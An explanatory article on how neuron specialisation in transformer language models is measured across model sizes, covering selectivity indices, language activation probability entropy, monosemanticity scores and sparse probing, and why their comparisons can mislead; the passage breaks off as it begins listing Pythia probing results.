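# Measuring neuron specialisation across model sizes, and what makes the comparisons unreliable

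## Neurons, specialisation and what changes when a model grows

Neuron specialisation is the degree to which a single neuron in a neural network responds to, or matters for, one property of the input and not others. Some neurons in a language model activate almost only for French text or for Go code, while others activate for many things with no apparent connection. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks compute internally, want to know how this mixture changes with model size. Studying a network neuron by neuron becomes more informative as models grow if the neurons become more specialised, but only more laborious if there are just more of them.

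### What counts as a neuron

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately, and in GPT-style models they hold about two thirds of the parameters (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*).

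An MLP layer first multiplies the residual vector x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function σ, such as ReLU or GeLU, to each number on its own. These functions let positive values through and flatten negative ones to zero or close to it. A last matrix brings the result back to the original length:

a = σ(W_in x + b_in), output = W_out a + b_out

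Each coordinate of a is a neuron. Its row of W_in determines which inputs activate it, and its column of W_out determines what it adds to the residual stream when it is active.

Many newer models, including Meta's Llama family, use gated layers, which have two input matrices. A gated layer applies the nonlinearity only to the output of the gate matrix, then multiplies the two outputs element by element: a = σ(W_gate x) × (W_up x). The neuron is again a coordinate of a, read after the multiplication and just before the final matrix. Activations in a plain layer are close to one-sided, but in a gated layer they can be large and positive or large and negative, and the two signs may occur on quite different inputs. A score designed for one-sided activations therefore can't be used on gated layers without changes.

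A 2,048-dimensional space has infinitely many coordinate systems, and meaningful directions need not line up with the default one, so single coordinates may not be worth studying. There is little reason to expect such alignment in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the neighbouring matrices and have essentially the same model. The neurons in an MLP layer can't be rotated this way because the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls coordinates of this kind a privileged basis. Neurons in such a basis could plausibly align with meaningful properties, though nothing guarantees it.

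Many researchers gave up on neurons in language models and turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) suggests this was premature. The researchers tested how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject ("The secretaries near the cars" should lead to "have", not "has"). They ranked neurons by estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top few, and froze all the others at their average activation. With about 200 neurons kept, the model retained almost all of its preference for the right verb. When they froze those 200 instead, it lost almost all of that preference. Sparse autoencoders needed circuits of about the same size.

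Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because those used the layer's output, after the final matrix, where the basis is no longer privileged. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap closed only with RelP, a newer way of estimating influence, so the parity depends on the method as well as the model.

The result concerns the size of a circuit. It doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has a single clear meaning, since neurons without one could also form a circuit that small. But it does make neurons a reasonable thing to measure. They are also convenient for comparing models of different sizes, because researchers don't have to train a separate dictionary for each model and decide how large it should be.

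### Features, and neurons that mix them

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is French". The field has no settled definition. Gurnee and colleagues count only properties that most humans would recognise, which is workable but excludes anything a network represents that people have no word for. A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. For example, one neuron in an early layer of the smallest model they studied responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the beginning of a phrase about covenants. Monosemanticity is much harder to establish than polysemanticity. Their neuron for French text also fires on French names in English text, and no finite search can rule out a very rare additional trigger.

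Polysemantic neurons are common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes clean neurons as rare in large language models and offers superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. This works because most features are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and only their difference is stored. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each feature occurs on 1% of tokens, both occur on one token in 10,000, and the readout captures about 99% of the variance in each feature.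 A purely linear readout never captures more than half of the variance, however rare the features are.

Real networks can represent a feature with several neurons that each respond to other features too. In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond to "social security" and to many other things. Their summed activation separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested.

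Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features sit on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues also review work on incidental polysemanticity: even when there is room for every feature, random initialisation can start several of them on the same neuron, and training may leave them there. So a count of mixed neurons doesn't measure superposition, and extra room alone doesn't guarantee cleaner neurons.

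### What a larger model could do with more neurons

One possibility is neuron splitting, in which several narrower neurons in a larger model replace a neuron for a broad feature in a small one. Elhage and colleagues saw a neuron for hexadecimal text split into neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, and a neuron for German words that look English split into neurons for single words, such as "die" in German. They noticed this pattern in models with an unusual activation function and did not investigate it in detail. Splitting complicates measurement. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a large model with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Each is more specialised than a general all-capitals neuron, but a search for a single all-capitals neuron will find a worse match in the large model than in the small one.

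The extra neurons might instead go to features that the small model lacked. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, each either learned or not, and that models learn the most frequently useful pieces first. If the k-th piece is useful with probability proportional to k^−(α+1), and every piece requires C parameters, then a model with N parameters learns roughly the first N/C pieces. Its loss falls towards a floor, and the gap above that floor shrinks in proportion to N^−α.

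Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others, and trained networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons on it. As network size increased, average loss fell smoothly, but the networks went from failing each subtask to solving it fairly abruptly, starting with the common ones. If the same holds for neurons, those for common features such as parts of speech should look much the same at every size, and those for rare facts should appear only above some threshold size.

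The evidence from actual language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues saw loss on most tokens improve at several model sizes, which fits the scaling model only if many pieces contribute to one prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the scaling model often predicts the effect of parameter count well but usually underestimates the effect of training steps. It also presents a rival "Domino" model, without claiming that this one fully describes scaling either.

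The new neurons could instead be mixed. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes a toy model in which all features overlap at every size. A wider model has lower loss only because the overlaps shrink, with their mean square falling in inverse proportion to the width, so loss can improve without any feature getting its own dimension. But width here means the width of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so it is unclear whether MLP neurons behave the same way.

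All of this can happen in one network. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most important features end up isolated, many less important ones stay mixed, and some are not represented at all. If importance falls off with rank r as r^−β, with β above 1, the number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β), where N here is the number of neurons. With β = 2, a hundred times the neurons gives ten times the isolated features. Those features also become cleaner, while the rest of the population does not. The exact rate depends on the assumption that the budget for isolating features grows in proportion to N. Still, asking whether a larger network has "more specialised neurons" is too simple, because the model predicts that these neurons become more numerous and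 more selective but make up a smaller proportion of the total.

### Four meanings of "more specialised"

Suppose a measure gives every neuron a score from 0 (no specialisation) to 1 (complete). A small model has 100 neurons, of which 10 score 0.9 and 90 score 0.1. A large model has 1,000 neurons, of which 50 score 0.95 and 950 score 0.08.

| Quantity | Small model | Large model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
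| Typical neuron (mean score) | 0.18 | 0.12 | falls |
| Best neuron for a given feature | 0.90 | 0.95 | rises |
| Number of specialised neurons | 10 | 50 | rises |
| Share of specialised neurons | 10% | 5% | falls |

Someone who reports the best neuron or the count will conclude that specialisation increases with scale, while someone who reports the mean or the share will conclude from the same scores that it decreases. Published findings on the Pythia models do point in opposite directions. Most of the fall in the mean comes from the smaller share of specialised neurons in the larger model. The mean would still have dropped to 0.14 if the unspecialised neurons had stayed at 0.1.

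The count and the share also depend on the threshold for calling a neuron specialised. If the table's threshold is 0.5, raising it to 0.92 leaves the small model with no specialised neurons, and the share then rises with model size, from zero to 5%.

The number and share of specialised neurons can also move in opposite directions in small trained networks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 known features and varied the number of neurons. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, but their share peaked at about one neuron per feature and then declined. They suspect that longer training would remove part of this decline.

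### What else changes along with size

A wider difficulty is that parameter count rarely changes alone. This is true even of Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on one collection of text, which is among the tidiest cases in the field. Gurnee and colleagues count about 12,000 neurons in its 70-million-parameter model (6 layers of 2,048) and about 524,000 in its 6.9-billion-parameter model (32 layers of 16,384). The larger model therefore has more layers and wider MLPs, and its residual stream is wider too.

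Depth matters because neurons in different layers do different things. Neurons in early layers often reassemble words that were split into tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues found signs of substantially more superposition in the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest. The third layer is halfway through the small model but still near the input of the large one.

The Pythia models also differ in how much training they received for their size. All of them were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 43 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, clean neurons for rare features kept appearing well after the loss had levelled off, so a large model that stopped early could look less specialised than it would eventually have become. In the quantization picture, holding the data fixed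 doesn't isolate the effect of size either. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out, parameters and unique data both limit the number of skills learned, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is to learn from.

Learning rate is easier to overlook. Developers usually lower it for larger models, and changing it alone can affect how many neurons specialise. In the same toy networks, with 1,024 neurons and equal final loss, Jermyn and colleagues got many more monosemantic neurons at high learning rates than at low ones.

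Models from different families also differ in their tokenizers and training data. Pythia's tokenizer keeps "Harvard" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into "Har" and "vard", and some neuron may then specialise in recombining the two pieces. A different tokenizer splits different words, so the model needs to recombine different pieces. The training data determine which features are common enough for a model to dedicate a neuron to them. A model trained on little code, for example, gains little from a neuron that distinguishes JavaScript from similar languages. A small GPT-2 and a large Qwen2.5 differ in all these respects.

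## Selectivity and entropy computed from activations

Researchers can score a neuron by running labelled text through the model, recording how the neuron responds to each label, and reducing the responses to one number. This doesn't require training a classifier or altering the network, and it takes little enough compute to do for every neuron in a large model. But the result depends on how researchers average the activations, which neurons they discard and which labels they choose, and any of these choices can create or hide a trend with model size.

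### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted their index from systems neuroscience, where similar ratios describe how strongly a brain cell prefers one stimulus. For each class of input, such as pictures of dogs or French text, they averaged the neuron's activation over all inputs in the class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the average response to all the other classes, then

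selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron with the same average for every class scores 0, and a neuron that responds to only one class scores 1. Doubling all of a neuron's activations doesn't change its score, so scores are comparable between models whose activations differ in scale.

Morcos and colleagues pointed out one weakness of the index: a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. The index can also overstate selectivity. A neuron that responds equally to two unrelated classes out of 1,000, and to nothing else, is polysemantic, but its μ_rest is only 1/999 of its μ_max, so its index is 0.998. With ten classes instead of 1,000, the same behaviour scores 0.80, so the number of labels affects the score even if the neuron stays the same.

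Weak responses to many classes cause a similar problem. A neuron that averages 10 on its preferred class and 0.5 on each of 999 others has an index of 0.90. If the classes are equally common, 98% of its total activation comes from the other classes. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports that the index overstated selectivity in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The most selective units missed many images of their preferred object, responded to many images without it, or both. The paper recommends measures from signal detection, which count hits and false alarms separately.

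To test whether a network needs selective units, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that penalised a high selectivity index. They found that the networks could lose much of their selectivity without losing accuracy. A high index describes what a neuron responds to, but is weak evidence of how much the network relies on it.

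A more basic difficulty with applying the index to language models is that it assumes average activations can't be negative. The early studies mostly used ReLU networks, where this is true. Most transformers instead use GeLU or SiLU, which let small negative values through, down to about −0.17 for GeLU and −0.28 for SiLU, so a neuron that is inactive on most tokens can easily have a negative average. If a neuron averages 0.10 on French and −0.05 on everything else, its index is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3, although the maximum is supposed to be 1. If the second average is −0.099, the index is 199. If the averages are −0.02 and −0.06, the index is −0.5, even though the neuron's average is still higher on French. A mean over thousands of such scores depends mostly on the few neurons whose denominators are close to zero. The problem is worse in gated layers, because their activations can be large and negative.

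*Feature contamination* (2024) measures the GeLU layers of an image model with a variant that takes absolute values in the denominator and compares the preferred class with the average over all classes, including the preferred one. The scores stay in range, but they are almost at the maximum whenever the two averages have opposite signs. A neuron with averages of 0.001 and −0.001 scores about the same as one with averages of 5 and −5. The number of neurons with averages of opposite signs could well differ between a small model and a large one, for reasons unrelated to specialisation. Replacing the average activation with the share of tokens on which the neuron fires is safer, because that share can't be negative.

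### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, built their measure on firing rates. Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, works as follows.

1. Run the model on text in each of K languages separately. For each neuron, record p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
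2. Divide each p_k by the sum over all languages, so that the results p′_k add up to one.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p′_k ln p′_k. It is 0 if the neuron fires in only one language, and ln K if it fires equally often in all of them.
4. Discard every neuron whose firing rate stays below a threshold in all languages. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all firing rates, taken over every neuron and every language.
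5. Rank the remaining neurons by entropy and keep the lowest, up to 1% of the neurons in the model. Assign each one to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the threshold.

In a gated layer, the first step uses only the gate's output before the multiplication, not what the neuron adds to the residual stream. SiLU is positive exactly when its input is positive, so the step depends only on the sign of that input, and an activation of 0.001 counts as much as one of 5.

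The table compares entropy with the selectivity index for some invented neurons. Both measures use firing rates in four domains, so the highest possible entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). The last column applies the threshold of 0.515 that Tang and colleagues obtained for LLaMA-2 70B.

| Firing rates in four domains | Index | Entropy (nats) | Passes the filter |
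|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.90 | 0.53 | no |
| 0.4%, 0.02%, 0.02%, 0.02% | 0.90 | 0.53 | no |
| 40%, 40%, 2%, 2% | 0.46 | 0.88 | no |
| 60%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.50 | 1.24 | yes |

The first neuron's rates sum to 0.46, and dividing by this sum gives 0.87 for the preferred domain and 0.043 for each of the others. The second neuron fires 100 times less often in every domain, but the division removes that difference, so both of its scores match the first neuron's. The two measures rank the last two neurons differently. The neuron that fires at 60% in one domain and 20% elsewhere is slightly more specialised by the index, but clearly less specialised by entropy, than the one that fires in two domains and hardly at all in the other two.

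The filter exists because normalisation makes nearly dead neurons look specialised. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that inactive neurons can reach a low entropy trivially. A neuron that fires only twice in the whole sample, both times on French, has an entropy of zero (a later section covers the bias from few firings). But the filter removes much more than dead neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and gets thresholds of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, a neuron has to fire on more than half of the tokens in some language to qualify. The first neuron in the table fails, although most people would call it highly specialised, and a neuron for one French idiom would also fail. LAPE therefore finds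 neurons that are active during most of a text in some language, but can't find the narrow neurons that splitting would produce.

Entropies also depend on which languages a study includes. Tang and colleagues used seven languages for LLaMA-2, which gives a maximum of 1.95 nats. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used 21, which gives a maximum of 3.04. Dividing by the maximum, ln K, puts both studies' entropies on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't make them comparable, because the choice of languages matters as well as their number. A neuron that fires equally often on French and Spanish, and on nothing else, has an entropy of 0 in a study that includes only French and 0.69 in a study that includes both.

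### What a percentile cut can show about model size

The last step of LAPE fixes the share of language-specific neurons in advance, at 1%. It would keep about 123 of the 12,288 neurons in Pythia's 70-million-parameter model and about 5,243 of the 524,288 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The count would rise by a factor of 43 even if the larger model's neurons were all much less specialised, as long as enough of them passed the filter. Some studies choose a different percentage, such as the 5% in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, but any fixed percentage has the same problem. The firing threshold is also a percentile, so its value changes from model to model.

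So a LAPE study can't establish that larger models have more language neurons, or a larger share of them, but it could still establish something about the neurons it selects. Tang and colleagues examined LLaMA-2 at three sizes and reported that neurons in the larger models tend to serve a single language. They based this on the pattern of damage from switching the neurons off, which the section on ablation covers. Their appendix also lists the number of neurons selected for each language in each layer, and these counts can be used to check the claim. The table assumes that they selected exactly 1% of neurons at each size.

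| LLaMA-2 model | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | 352,000 | 553,000 | 2,290,000 |
| Neurons kept (1%) | 3,500 | 5,500 | 22,900 |
| Languages per kept neuron | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| English share of assignments | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Assignments in the first two layers | 26% | 27% | 22% |

The number of languages per neuron rises slightly with model size, whereas it should fall towards 1 if neurons in larger models tended more towards a single language. The rise is too small to show that they become less specialised, particularly since the threshold for assigning a neuron to a language differs between the models. Judged by activations, the selected neurons are about equally exclusive at all three sizes, though switching neurons off may reveal something that firing rates don't.

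*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron can count as language-specific under LAPE even if several languages share it. This is common among related languages. Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are in both the Swedish and Danish sets, about three quarters of each.

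The table's two remaining rows show how the selected neurons divide among languages and layers, which the cut doesn't fix. English has by far the fewest at every size. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, found the same in every model they examined. Tang and colleagues suspect that a language which dominates the training data needs few dedicated neurons, and English makes up about 90% of LLaMA-2's data. But English also has among the fewest in BLOOM, a multilingual model whose data are only a third English. BLOOM's counts add up to 445 neurons for English and 2,823 for Indonesian, which makes up 1.4% of the data. English may also have few because text in other languages contains English names and phrases, which makes neurons for English fire there too and raises their entropy.

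About a quarter of the assignments fall in the first two layers at each size of LLaMA-2, even though the 70B model has 80 layers and the 7B model only 32. Most of the rest are close to the output. This pattern looks stable within the family, but it doesn't extend to other families. BLOOM has almost no language neurons in the first 20 of its 30 layers, and Gurgurov and colleagues found few in the first half of Llama 3.1 8B. Someone comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

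Researchers could use LAPE to compare specialisation across model sizes if they changed its last two steps. They would set the same firing and entropy thresholds for all models, say 10% of tokens and 0.5 nats, and report how many neurons pass at each size. Both the count and the share could then rise or fall with size. The result would still depend on the thresholds, so reporting the whole distribution of entropies would be better.

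### The monosemanticity score

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, wanted a measure that they could compute during training, without labelled text. They reasoned that a monosemantic neuron should activate rarely, and far from its usual value when it does. Their monosemanticity score applies to one activation z at a time. It is the squared distance from the neuron's mean, divided by the neuron's variance:

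φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

Without labels, φ measures how rarely a neuron fires. If a neuron outputs either zero or a fixed positive value, and fires on a fraction p of inputs, then φ is (1 − p)/p whenever it fires. A neuron that fires on one input in 1,000 scores 999 each time, whether those inputs are all in French or have nothing in common. Averaging φ over all inputs doesn't distinguish these cases, because the average is 1 for every neuron, by the definition of variance.

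To learn about specialisation from φ, one has to bring back the labels, average φ within each class and see whether one class stands out. Suppose a class holds a quarter of the text, and a neuron fires on every token of that class and nowhere else. Its mean activation is a quarter of its firing value, so it scores (3/4)² / (3/16) = 3 on the class and 1/3 on the rest of the text. If the neuron instead fires on only half of the tokens in the class, it is a worse detector, but its score on the class rises to 25/7, or about 3.6. Even with labels, then, the score mixes selectivity with how rarely the neuron fires. The score also ignores direction because it squares the deviation from the mean, so a neuron that fires everywhere except on the class scores 3 as well.

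Wang and colleagues designed the score to test their hypothesis that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They had noticed that switching off a neuron for French did less damage in larger Pythia models. If the hypothesis is right, suppressing monosemantic neurons should improve a small model. When they did this while fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, its average on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2.

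The evidence about size comes from the follow-up study, *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025). Wang, Di and colleagues drew 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three datasets that Gurnee and colleagues had assembled, labelled by human language, programming language, and subset of a text collection, with nine labels each. For each neuron, they found the label with the highest average score and compared the scores on inputs with that label to the scores on all inputs. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they are completely separate.

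The statistic fell as the models grew on all three datasets, although the smallest model did not fit this trend on programming languages, where the scores seem unreliable for reasons discussed below. The average score on each neuron's best label also fell with model size across layers.

Together, the two results suggest that the typical neuron in a larger Pythia model distinguishes less sharply between these labels. Rarer firing alone is unlikely to explain both results, because it could explain a fall in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic but not a fall in the average score. In the example above, if the neuron fires on half the tokens in the class instead of all of them, the statistic falls from 0.75 to 0.375, but the average score rises from 3 to 3.6. This is only a rough check, because real neurons don't switch between two fixed values.

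This finding is about the typical neuron, whose score can fall while the number of specialised neurons grows, as in the model of Dravid and colleagues. The sample can't show whether that is happening here. It contains a thousand neurons from each model, about 8% of those in the smallest and 0.2% of those in the largest. That is enough to estimate an average but much too few to tell whether the most specialised neurons become more specialised as models grow.

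Nine language labels also cover very little of what a model represents. If the extra neurons in a large model respond to dates, place names or quotation marks, they will fire in all nine languages and look unspecialised on the language dataset. Both the average score and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would fall, although the extra neurons might be as monosemantic as any in the small model.

It is also not certain which neurons the study measured. Wang and colleagues state that one layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model has 5,242,880 neurons, but its MLP layers have 10,240 each. The larger figure equals the width of the residual stream, 2,560, multiplied by a context of 2,048 tokens. Their training method acts on the output of whole transformer blocks, which is the residual stream. If they also drew the 1,000 random neurons from there, the scores describe residual stream coordinates,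 and there is no particular reason to expect those to line up with features.

The same study also suppressed high-scoring neurons during pretraining, in Pythia models of three sizes trained for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy improved by about 2% on average on three question-answering tests, but fell in most comparisons on an easier test. Dropout (switching off random units during training) produced the same average gain for the 410-million-parameter model when tested without worked examples. The suppression method penalises any large deviation from a neuron's mean activation, whatever the input, so a gain doesn't show that monosemantic neurons were reducing accuracy. Even if it did, it would not show that large models have fewer of them.

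### When the labels don't match what a neuron responds to

All these measures take the labels as given, so if a neuron responds to something that merely coincides with a label, its score reflects that coincidence. Wang and colleagues found a problem with labels in the 70-million-parameter model when they counted how many of the top 1% of activations occurred on inputs outside the neuron's best label. The share was 5.2% when the labels were human languages, 21.8% when they were subsets of the text collection, and 67% when they were programming languages. The model was the same each time, so results can differ far more between datasets than one would expect them to differ between model sizes.

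They also searched the Pythia models for neurons that identify a single programming language well. Of the 37 they found, 21 were for Python and none were for HTML or XML. They suggest that either the models' abilities are uneven or the dataset is weak. One plausible reason for the lack of HTML and XML neurons is that the two languages look alike. A neuron for tags in angle brackets would fire on both, so it would score poorly as a detector of each when they are labelled separately.

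The label "language" has a similar weakness, because languages usually differ in script as well as in vocabulary and grammar. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated script from vocabulary and grammar by using a standard transliteration program to convert copies of sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Japanese into Latin letters. They ran LAPE separately on the original and converted text, with the usual 95th-percentile filter and 1% cut, and compared the selected neurons.

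The two sets were mostly different, though they should have been nearly the same if the neurons tracked the language. The overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. For two sets of equal size, this means that they share about 20% and 40% of their neurons, respectively. The overlap between the neurons for romanised text and those for English was close to zero. Even removing accents from the romanised text changed much of the selection.

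In a second experiment, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the words and the script, and the overlap stayed around 0.60. LAPE's selection is therefore fairly stable when the tokens stay the same, and depends much more on spelling than on word order. This is evidence against attributing a low overlap simply to instability in LAPE, even though a small change in entropy can move a neuron across the 1% line.

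Part of the effect must come from the tokenizer, which encodes romanised Hindi and Hindi in its own script as different tokens. But the sets still differed in the middle layers, where one might expect spelling to matter less. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap peaked at about 0.3 around the ninth of 16 layers.

The models might also just not understand romanised text, so Verma and colleagues had them translate it into English and scored the similarity to a reference translation. Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 on romanised Russian, not far below its 0.75 on ordinary Russian, so poor comprehension is not a good explanation for Russian. The gap is wider for Hindi (0.42 against 0.72) and Japanese (0.14 against 0.67). A model that barely understands romanised Japanese is unlikely to activate its Japanese neurons on it. The argument that these neurons track script is therefore strongest for Russian and weakest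 for the languages that transliteration distorts most.

Other LAPE results fit the same explanation. Tang and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters but are not related, have about a quarter of their neurons in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 681 neurons for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan, but usually far fewer for languages in Latin script. Since the total is fixed at 1%, selecting more neurons for languages with distinctive scripts leaves fewer for the others, so a study that adds Tibetan to its sample will find fewer French neurons in the same model.

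How well labels match neurons may also change with model size. From Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the neurons for the two scripts more than doubled, and the translation score for romanised Hindi rose from 0.14 to 0.42. The two models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause. If larger models do use more of the same neurons for both scripts, a "Hindi neuron" in a small model mostly detects Hindi's script, while one in a larger model somewhat more often detects the language itself. LAPE on ordinary text could give both neurons the same entropy.

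## Sparse probes: how few neurons are needed to detect a feature

Sparse probing measures how few neurons are needed to detect a given feature, such as "this text is French", whereas selectivity indices and entropies describe which labels a given neuron prefers. If a single neuron detects the feature nearly as well as the best few hundred, the feature is concentrated in that neuron. Much of the evidence that larger models are more specialised comes from sparse probing, but its scores are easy to misread.

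### Building and scoring a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons. From the d activations in a layer it computes

w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_d a_d + b

with at most k of the weights different from zero, and it predicts that the feature is present when the sum is positive. For k = 1 this is just a threshold on one neuron.

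The usual score for a probe is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of positive examples that it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both precision and recall are high.

High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron is polysemantic or responds to something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another fires on most verbs but not on passive ones.

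Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 16,384 neurons has about 10^19 possible sets of five. The simplest method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations with and without the feature, and keeps the top k. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them, and repeats with smaller and smaller k. Optimal sparse probing searches until it can prove that no other set of k neurons fits the training data better. Gurnee and colleagues limited it to 50 candidate neurons and one minute per probe, and it often reached the time limit for larger k. After each method, they refitted a logistic regression on the chosen neurons alone and tested it on held-out examples.

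The choice of method hardly affected the scores. With one neuron, the mean-difference method averaged an F1 of 0.832 and the exact search 0.831. With eight neurons, they averaged 0.890 and 0.902, though the exact search took about 180 times as long. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.573 with one neuron and 0.755 with eight.

Methods with similar scores can choose different neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared two criteria for selecting neurons that distinguish AI-written from human text, using the same data for both. The neurons chosen by both criteria made up only 5% to 19% of those chosen by either. *H-Neurons* (2025) used a sparse probe to find neurons that predict when a model will hallucinate. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined this work and confirmed that such neurons are predictive, but found that the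 probe picks representatives from groups of correlated neurons. A sparse probe can therefore show that a few neurons are enough to detect a feature, but it cannot rule out that others carry the same information. For example, a large model with ten interchangeable neurons that detect French could get the same score as a small model with one.

### Reading the curve

To measure specialisation, researchers train probes on k neurons for many values of k and plot F1 against k. If the curve starts high and stays flat, one neuron carries most of the layer's information about the feature. If it climbs steadily, the information is spread across neurons.

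Comparisons across model sizes should separate how high F1 is from how much it rises with k, the number of neurons the probe uses. Suppose F1 rises from 0.70 at k = 1 to 0.80 at k = 256 in a small model, and from 0.80 to 0.90 in a large one. The large model's best neuron is a better detector, but extra neurons add the same 0.10 in both models, so the feature may just be easier for any probe to detect in the large model. Probes without a sparsity limit also improve with model size. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models, with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters excluding embeddings, on the same dataset with the same tokenizer. They then froze the transformer layers and trained probes to find who did what to whom in a sentence. F1 rose from 0.36 in the smallest model to 0.45 in the largest.

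Comparing F1 scores across features needs more care, because the lowest meaningful score depends on how common the feature is in the dataset. A probe that labels every example positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positive examples. In the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues, such a probe has an F1 of 0.20 for each human language, where 11% of the examples are positive, and 0.67 for a person's gender, where half are.

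A perfect score at k = 1 shows that one neuron is enough to detect a feature, but that neuron may also respond to many other features, so the score covers only half of what "specialised" usually means. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measure the two properties with separate entropies, one over the concepts that a unit predicts and one over the units that predict a concept. In sparse autoencoders for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, they found that most units predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many units, and the performance of sparse probes generally levelled off at about ten units.

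### Results for seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 features in ten categories:

- the human language of a text, the programming language of a file, and the source of a document
- parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, and morphology such as verb tense
- plain-text properties such as capitalisation, compound words, and LaTeX markup
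- facts about people, such as their occupation.

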